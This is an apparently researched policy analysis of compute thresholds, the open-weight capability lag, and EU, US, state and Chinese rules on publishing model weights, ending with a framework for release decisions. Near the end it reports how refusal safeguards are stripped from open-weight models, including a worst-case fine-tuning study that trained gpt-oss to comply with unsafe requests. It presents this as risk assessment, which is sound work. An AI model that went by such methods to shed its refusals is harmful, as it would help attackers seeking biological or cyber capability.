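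But the MIRI figures are fragile. The yearly gain was 2x at one score level and about 30,000x at the level just below it. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic attributed the result to Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both and still got a median of 16x, though the weighted average fell to 44x, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain. Newer models may be better prepared for the tests, and reasoning models do more of their computation when they are used, so part of the apparent saving is computation that has moved from training to use.

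Comparing only a few models can give a misleading estimate of how quickly training efficiency improves. Llama 3.1 405B used about 11.5 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and did better on the developers' tests. If that were the trend, efficiency would improve about 350x a year, which is implausible.

The rate is even less certain near the threshold, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Those experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, ten million times below the EU's threshold. The opinion piece's estimate is 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, which puts the wait between seven months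 and a little over three years. That range is too wide for a legislator to design a fixed schedule around, but even the longest wait in it is short for a statute.

Cheaper chips let more developers pay for the compute an ability needs, even though the amount needed stays the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3x a year. Combined with the older estimate of a threefold yearly efficiency gain, this means the cost of a given ability falls 3.9-fold a year and reaches a tenth after 1.7 years. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. At those rates, a developer could match the result for about $7 million within two years.

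### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The comparison uses its Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a continually updated set of results. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured a gap of three months and 7 points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly.

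A single index hides differences among skills and depends on which tests go into it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen. The public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. The private tests may overstate the gap, however, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve degraded versions.

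A lag in months can also make open models sound closer than they are, because it shows when an older ability became available for download but indicates little about how much more the newest closed model can do. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project using another index, found in June that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

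*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute used specific cyber tasks and simulated networks, so its figures don't cover biology, persuasion or general reasoning. The testers also did not tune their set-up to the open models, so the results probably slightly understate those models' abilities.

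Other evidence is broadly consistent with this. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, at six to seven months. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest closed models. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come close enough to undercut the case for restricting closed ones such as Anthropic's Mythos. "Moot" seems too strong when the gap is still around half a year, since defenders can use that time to fix the flaws a restricted model finds. But restricting the closed model provides only months, so a policy that needs years will also need other measures.

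DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute falls just short of 10^25 FLOP, yet on AISI's tests it matched closed models that had led the field only a few months earlier. If officials count only pre-training, a model with nearly the latest cyber skills falls below a threshold meant to catch the most advanced models. Counting its later training would probably bring it above the threshold, but the next such model may stay below even when later training is counted.

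### Whether a crude filter is good enough

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made the fullest case against relying on compute. She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over other numbers. Harms such as toxic text and leaked private data also occur in models far below either threshold. A threshold also gives developers a reason to keep their training compute below it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* similarly argues that developers already want to save compute and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

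Hooker's best-known examples are small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. However, these examples compare the models' size rather than their compute. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which came out after she wrote, support her point better because Llama was the weaker model despite using more compute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, contrasts FLOP thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight. Doctors use the birth-weight threshold because good evidence ties it to harm, and nobody has comparable evidence for FLOP.

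Heim and Koessler accept much of this. In their account, compute predicts a model's error on text, error predicts ability, and ability predicts risk, with some accuracy lost at every step. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They disagree with Hooker about the purpose of a threshold, which they see as only a first filter for choosing which models to test. Similarly, American environmental officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment.

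If a threshold works as a filter, catching a harmless model matters little. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument about registration, where a threshold set too low means some extra paperwork. The paper accepts that a rule against deploying a model would need much more careful justification. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that compute alone should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

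A missed model is harder to excuse, because models below the threshold don't get the tests that would have revealed the mistake. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought later training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed from around April 2024, and they link this partly to reasoning models. That is a faster change than Heim and Koessler expected, though leading models have remained expensive to train.

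The better defence of a threshold is that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* notes that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If that continues, a regulator who tests every model above a high threshold should learn of a dangerous ability before smaller developers can reproduce it. The threshold can therefore provide an early warning even if it misses many later models.

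### What publication does to the argument

Officials who test a large model before its release get just as much early warning whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights. If they miss something, though, publishing the weights removes the chance to recover.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, and nobody tests it. Six months later, researchers discover that it has a dangerous capability. If the model is closed, the developer can restrict it, add monitoring or switch it off, and the regulator can lower the threshold before the next such model arrives. If the weights are public, lowering the threshold helps only with the next model. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

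A published model can also become more dangerous after a correct decision to exempt it, because users keep finding ways to improve it. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than current abilities would require, to allow for future enhancement methods. They cite gains of 5 to 20 times from such methods, so this margin covers the smaller gains but not the largest. The developer of a closed model can revisit the decision when a new method appears, but the margin for published weights has to last as long as anyone keeps the files. Hooker's objection is therefore stronger for open models, and the sensible response is to set a larger margin for models that developers intend to publish.

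### Lowering, updating or adding tests

Lowering the threshold to keep pace with efficiency gains would soon extend the rule to universities and start-ups it was never meant to cover. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP would fall in about 2.4 years to 7.2 × 10^23, roughly the compute Meta used to train a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop. At 16x a year, it would fall that far in under a year.

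A fixed threshold catches more models over time as more developers can afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Efficiency gains therefore give officials reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that a given ability can become less dangerous if, for example, defenders gain more from it than attackers do. In that case, a regulator could lower the threshold more slowly than efficiency improves, or not at all.

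A regulator could instead set the threshold relative to current models. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's releases, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model. Either version keeps the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold rises as leading models advance, while the compute needed for existing abilities falls. If the largest training runs grow fourfold and efficiency improves threefold each year, an ability that first required the largest training run would be achievable with compute below the one-tenth threshold after about eleven months. A percentile is also harder to apply to open-weight models because anyone can publish a modified copy, so the result depends heavily on which of the thousands of uploads count as models.

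A threshold that moves with each new generation of models suits a regulator who wants to study them. A regulator who wants to keep a known dangerous ability out of circulation needs a threshold that falls over time, so a single number cannot serve both purposes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests adding a second, smaller threshold to catch models that extra computation could make much stronger. The essay acknowledges that any rule counting computation at the time of use would depend on what each user does, which a regulator cannot see when the weights are published.

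Whatever formula sets the threshold, someone has to be able to change it promptly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators power to revise thresholds quickly, and cites the EU, where the Commission can amend its threshold without a new law. With the open-weight lag at four to eight months, a review every two years would let several generations of published models through between revisions.

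Capability tests deal more directly with models whose compute is a poor guide to their capabilities. Heim and Koessler would test only models above the compute threshold, which limits costs but leaves the models it misses untested. For open-weight models, it makes sense to run at least a short set of tests before publication even on those well below the threshold, since a bad result can't change anything afterwards. The testers should also retrain the model to bring out its hidden abilities, as Heim and Koessler recommend for any serious evaluation, because some users will do the same.

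*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects tests as the main trigger because evaluators can only look for dangers someone has thought of. A large training run is a reason for caution even when a model passes every known test, so a high compute threshold remains useful alongside tests that also cover models below it.

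## How existing and proposed rules treat published weights

Legislators who set a threshold must also decide whether publishing a model's weights changes a developer's duties. Some rules lighten the duties when the weights are public, some draw no distinction, and some require a licence or prior review for publication. By mid-November 2026, the European Union and California had rules in force, and New York had one due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The US government had withdrawn its only general control on weights, and China had published a draft.

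### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers every general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires each provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. The other two still apply because, according to the Act's preamble, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal its training data.

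This exemption does not cover all open-weight models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires such permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which limits commercial integration, would probably also fail to qualify.

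The exemption does not apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever their licence. Article 51 presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering.

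The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider above it can argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission can designate a model below it using other criteria, including parameter count, benchmark results and the number of business users. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with estimated pre-training compute 3 per cent below the threshold, could therefore come under the stricter duties even if DeepSeek showed that the model's total training compute was also below it.

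According to the preamble, early notice matters most for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance becomes harder to secure after release. The Act allows publication, but uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market, so the provider must test the model and reduce its risks first. A company outside the EU, such as Moonshot, must also appoint a representative in the EU if its model is above the threshold.

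Some of the continuing duties fit published weights badly. A developer can't see most of what people do with their own copies, so it will learn of many incidents only from the news or from users who choose to report them. The duty to protect the weights makes little sense once they are public. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show compliance, requires signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish or delete them. It also exempts from this requirement any model less capable than one already available for download.

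These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can end access to a hosted model within hours, but if the weights have been published, it can remove the developer's download page and perhaps some copies on other European sites.

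### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first to become law in a group of state measures that includes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state can fine these larger companies up to $1 million per violation.

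The statute contains no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes posting the weights. It distinguishes open from closed models in the security duty, which requires a company's framework to cover protection of *unreleased* weights.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also affects open models. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It excludes information that is already public in similar form, but only if the public source is something other than a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk because an existing open-weight model gives the same information.

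Because publishing weights tends to reduce revenue, the revenue test will usually leave open-weight developers in the lighter tier. If a start-up trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earned $20 million from support contracts, California would require a transparency report and incident reports from it, but no framework. Most open-weight developers don't reach even that tier. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI's data, put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and as of 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26. China supplies most of the leading open-weight models, so SB 53 currently does not cover most of them.

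The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including by publishing its weights. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it in December 2025. The final law is weaker and close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It requires companies to report incidents faster than California does, within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Like California's law, it contains no exemption for open weights and relies on disclosure, so neither state can stop a developer from publishing weights.

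### The published exclusion and the withdrawn US control

The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers, have long excluded most technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a website open to everyone is enough. Under this published exclusion, a company may need a licence to send a technical file to a foreign customer but not to post the same file publicly.

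Regulators chose this exclusion and have made exceptions to it. Certain files for 3D-printing firearms stay controlled after publication, as does some encryption software unless its publisher notifies the government. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for model weights, though it would probably face a free-speech challenge.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department instead introduced a control that left the exclusion for published weights intact. It added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to its list of controlled goods and technology, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries. The department reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, and that the strongest open models were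 less capable than the strongest closed ones.

A second exclusion exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Restricting their weights would have made little sense when anyone could download a better model, and the exclusion would have narrowed the control automatically as open models improved. But it also would have let a single company narrow the control by publishing a model. A firm whose closed model was well ahead of every open one would have needed a licence to export the weights privately. If it had posted them publicly instead, the control would no longer have covered that model or any weaker closed model, including those of its competitors.

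The control never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule and not enforce it in the meantime. No general licence requirement for model weights has replaced it. However, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict access to closed models, including Fable 5.

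### Federal testing before release

Federal policy has since turned towards testing. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, the order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

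In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government's testing framework exempted open models. If so, the exemption relieves developers of very little, because participation is voluntary, and the government loses early access to the models it would be least able to correct later.

Congress has considered making such reviews compulsory. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters account of a draft bill that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

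The negotiators had not published a text, so it is unknown whether the draft treats open weights separately. Reuters described the draft's target as the most advanced models and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. All three keep their best models closed. A threshold set at that level would leave out an open-weight model six months behind them, even if the government had blocked an equally capable closed model six months earlier.

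The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is more detailed. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

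MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no separate treatment of open weights. A review before first release would suit them well. To guard against official delay, the bill lets the developer deploy if the government misses its deadline. That rule suits open weights less well, because advice that arrived after the weights were public could only affect the next version. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

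### China's draft export catalogue

China already keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 more, 23 of them in AI, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). An annex describes them in detail. An analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six of the AI entries as prohibitions and 17 as restrictions, which require a licence.

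#### How the criteria combine

Press reports and lawyers disagree about which large models the draft covers. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, described a restriction on models that are both trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. On that reading, the restriction would not cover a huge model trained only on ordinary data.

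Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an international law firm, treats important data and model scale as separate grounds for control. So do JT&N and ChinaTalk. Their version is as follows:

- A model that a company offers as a service after training it on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, falls under a prohibition.
- A model that a company offers as a service after training it on "important data" needs a licence. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.
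- The core technology of a model needs a licence if the model used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, *or* has at least 2 trillion parameters, *or* ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

A warning in JT&N's analysis supports the lawyers' reading. A model falls outside the important-data entry if such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training material and the developer meets several other conditions, or if the data is lawfully public. JT&N warns that this doesn't exempt the model from the core-technology entry, a warning that would be pointless if a model had to meet both tests to be covered.

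The parameter threshold will matter much sooner than the compute threshold. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the parameter threshold. But because only 104 billion are active per token, it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. ChinaTalk lists only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. More are likely to follow, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

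ChinaTalk argues that total parameters are a better guide than FLOP to the strongest Chinese models, because China's developers are short of chips and build large mixture-of-experts models that use little computation per token. That is a fair description of current Chinese models, but developers choose the number of parameters, and a company that wants to avoid a licence could stop at 1.9 trillion with little loss of ability.

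The top-ten test is meant to catch such a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and roughly 10^25 FLOP of training compute, could fall under the draft only through this test. The test covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency and other unspecified qualities, as measured by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms at home or abroad, none of which the draft names. A cheap, popular model might qualify through usage alone. Because the test applies at the time of export, a model could need a licence one month and not the next if a rival overtook it.

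#### Weights, source code and agents

Besides finished weights, the core technology in the third entry includes key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for improving training and making the model run faster. JT&N advises companies to check each of these separately, because supplying one of them abroad can count as an export even if the whole model stays in China. The Chinese draft is considerably broader here than the American control of 2025, which applied only to the weights.

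The draft has separate entries for agents. Technology that lets agents plan tasks, work with other agents, use tools or make strategic decisions would need a licence if it met set performance levels. The measures include how many steps an agent can carry out and how often it succeeds. A product would not need a licence just because its maker calls it an agent. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performance agents for use in defence, core government systems and critical information infrastructure. It would also prohibit exports of AI that generates and disguises malicious code to attack such systems. AI that helps find software flaws is also useful to defenders, and it would need a licence if it passed specified benchmarks.

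Under China's proposed export controls on AI, how a company delivers a model would matter as much as what the model can do. In answers to journalists reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Installing the model on servers abroad would be an export, whether the servers belonged to the customer or the Chinese company, though the company could get an automatic licence for its own servers. Lightweight versions that run on a user's device would not be controlled, but JT&N points out that nobody has defined "lightweight".

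#### How publication would work

The notice excludes technology that has *already* entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Akin reads this exclusion as covering every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. K3's weights and the training software that Moonshot released with them would therefore not be controlled, even though K3 exceeds the parameter threshold.

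New releases need a licence, but the ministry lists open-sourcing among the exports that can have an automatic one, along with running a company's own data centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that models already open-sourced are outside the control and that future ones can have automatic licences. The next K3 would therefore need a licence before its weights went online, whereas under the American exclusion its developer could post them without one. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technology, so a company that had trained a model on core data would have no legal way to publish it.

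The ministry promises that automatic licensing will in effect allow export as soon as a company files its report. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam quotes, thinks it is unclear what this will mean in practice. Ordinary Chinese licensing is based on a deal between two parties, with provisional approval before serious negotiations and a licence once there is a contract, but publishing weights involves no buyer or contract. The draft's registration form does include a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group.

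Only the registration requirement is in force so far. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. JT&N gives licensing model weights as an example. An open licence also permits foreigners to use the weights, so a developer about to publish a model above one of the thresholds would be wise to register, although Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled.

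#### After the comments closed

The comment period ended on 15 November, and the catalogue was still a proposal on 17 November. That day, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that companies were already releasing models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Tencent reduced these abilities in its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights.

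It is hard to tell how much of this the draft caused. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written by the Stanford scholar Graham Webster before the draft appeared, notes that Alibaba had already kept its top model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. But the draft also gives developers with a large model nearly ready a reason to publish it soon, because, as ChinaTalk observes, weights published before the catalogue takes effect would fall under the exclusion.

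### Exempting publication or controlling it

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Published weights | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Exempt from documentation if the licence is free and open-source | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or Commission designation | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No exemption | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
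| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports, plus a risk framework for large companies | No exemption | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue for the main duties | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | No exemption | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
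| US ECCN 4E091 | Closed weights from 10^26 operations | Export licence | Excluded, as were closed models weaker than the best open one | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US order of June 2026 and testing framework | "Covered frontier models" | None: voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Exempt, according to the Wall Street Journal | In effect |
| US Senate draft | The most advanced models | Duty of care, with government power to block release | Unknown | No published text |
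| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models", which the Commerce Department would define in regulations | NSA review before release | No known exemption | In committee |
| China's draft catalogue | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank, with separate entries for sensitive data | Export licence or prohibition | Past releases excluded, new ones eligible for an automatic licence | Proposal, with interim registration in force |

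Neither the American exclusion nor the Chinese draft restricts weights that are already public. Webster notes that withdrawing them would have no practical effect, though companies might take down their own copies to comply formally. If only the developer has the weights, the American exclusion lets the developer remove them from export control by posting them, while the Chinese draft treats posting them as an export.

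The best argument for the American approach is substitution. If a comparable model is already available from another country, stopping a company from publishing its own protects no one and loses the company users and influence. Control also directly harms the researchers and small firms that depend on open weights. The substitution argument is strong for a model that only matches what people can already download, and it was the basis for excluding weaker closed models from 4E091. But the exclusion for published weights also covers a model that would clearly be the most capable open-weight release so far, and there the argument fails because no substitute exists yet.

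The case for reviewing releases in advance is that officials can later approve a release they wrongly delayed but can't reverse one they wrongly allowed. The delay can be short. The NSA review in the American AI Security Act would take at most 60 days, while estimates put open-weight models about four to eight months behind closed ones. A two-month delay would hurt a company whose model may be outdated within a year, but it would not amount to a ban on open models.

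A power to stop publication can also serve purposes other than safety. ChinaTalk classifies the draft's controls on large models as mainly protecting intellectual property rather than state security. The opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow of open models, though it isn't doing so. A licence that officials grant on filing leaves no time to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it does create a record of who is publishing what and a procedure that the government could slow down later.

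The EU's approach mostly avoids that discretion. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train doesn't need permission to publish it, but must first test the model and reduce its risks, and the Commission can fine developers that don't. This leaves the decision to publish with the developer, who knows the model best and has the most to gain from releasing it. Any fine would come only after the weights were public, so the system depends heavily on how well developers judge their own models before release.

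## How to decide whether and how to release weights

Under the EU's and California's rules, a developer that meets its duties can decide for itself whether to publish a model's weights. It can also choose something between secrecy and publication, such as running the model on its own servers, giving a few vetted researchers access, waiting some months, or publishing a weaker model. Because publication can't be undone, it makes sense to start with the options that let the developer change its mind.

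### From hosted access to full release

| Option | What it preserves | What it gives up | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Monitoring, repairs and the power to cut off a user | Users' control of their data, and research that needs the weights | Yes, at any time |
| Access for vetted users | Research and defensive work that public safeguards would block | Access for everyone without credentials | Yes on the developer's servers, but not reliably after a download |
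| Delayed release | Time to find flaws and prepare defences, with openness later | Some months of benefit while the model ages | Until the publication date |
| Release of smaller or older models | Local use, adaptation and research | The newest abilities | No, but a mistake usually costs less |
| Release after capability tests | The full benefits of open weights for models that pass | Time, testing costs and the models that fail | Until publication, after which any danger the tests missed stays public |
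| Immediate full release | The fastest and widest use | The chance to discover a danger first | No |

With hosted access, people use the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can see what users do and fix a weak safeguard quickly. But users have to send the developer their data and accept its rules about what the model may discuss.

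*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is the most detailed proposal for the middle of the range. It was written in July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026. Under the proposal, most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a hosted environment that gives no access to the weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

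Vetted downloads are the weak point of this scheme. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's first LLaMA model, from March 2023, as evidence that limits on who may hold the weights are hard to enforce. One careless or dishonest researcher can make a restricted model public. A developer should therefore allow vetted downloads only for models whose leak it could tolerate, and keep the rest in a sandbox.

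Developers can also vet users for access to a single ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' laboratory skills, suggests that developers suppress one of the three abilities it measures for all users: evading the safety checks on DNA orders. Accredited researchers could still have tiered access to the other two. This is simple on a hosted service, but with open weights it works only if the developer can permanently leave an ability out of the model.

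How long it is useful to delay releasing weights depends on competitors. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind closed ones, so if a developer waited a year, someone else would probably have released a similar open-weight model by then.

A developer can combine these options. OpenAI did so in August 2025 when it published gpt-oss-120b, which was weaker than its best closed models and had been through special tests. OpenAI described those tests in detail, so gpt-oss is a good example for tracing the decision step by step.

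### Name the harm and test without safeguards

A developer should begin by specifying who might do what with the model, and with what resources. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often group different threats under headings such as "cybersecurity". Finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses because the attackers and the defences differ.

OpenAI chose biology and cyber attacks. Its internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, set a "High" level for each danger. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI left out a third danger it tracks, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far below High.

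The next step is to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, Financial Times report in The Irish Times, 2026). The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original refused. The newspaper used a free tool, and its maker said people had created more than 3,500 such models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called this a known challenge for all open models and said it tests its own models rigorously before launch.

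How often the published version refuses requests is therefore a poor measure of the risk of releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model but had skilled staff, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they trained the model as this attacker would. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained it further in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

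In biology, the training raised scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused requests. On OpenAI's four internal tests, the altered model beat the closed model o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the training made almost no difference. The altered model scored below o3, and no model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, which training on hacking problems did not fix.

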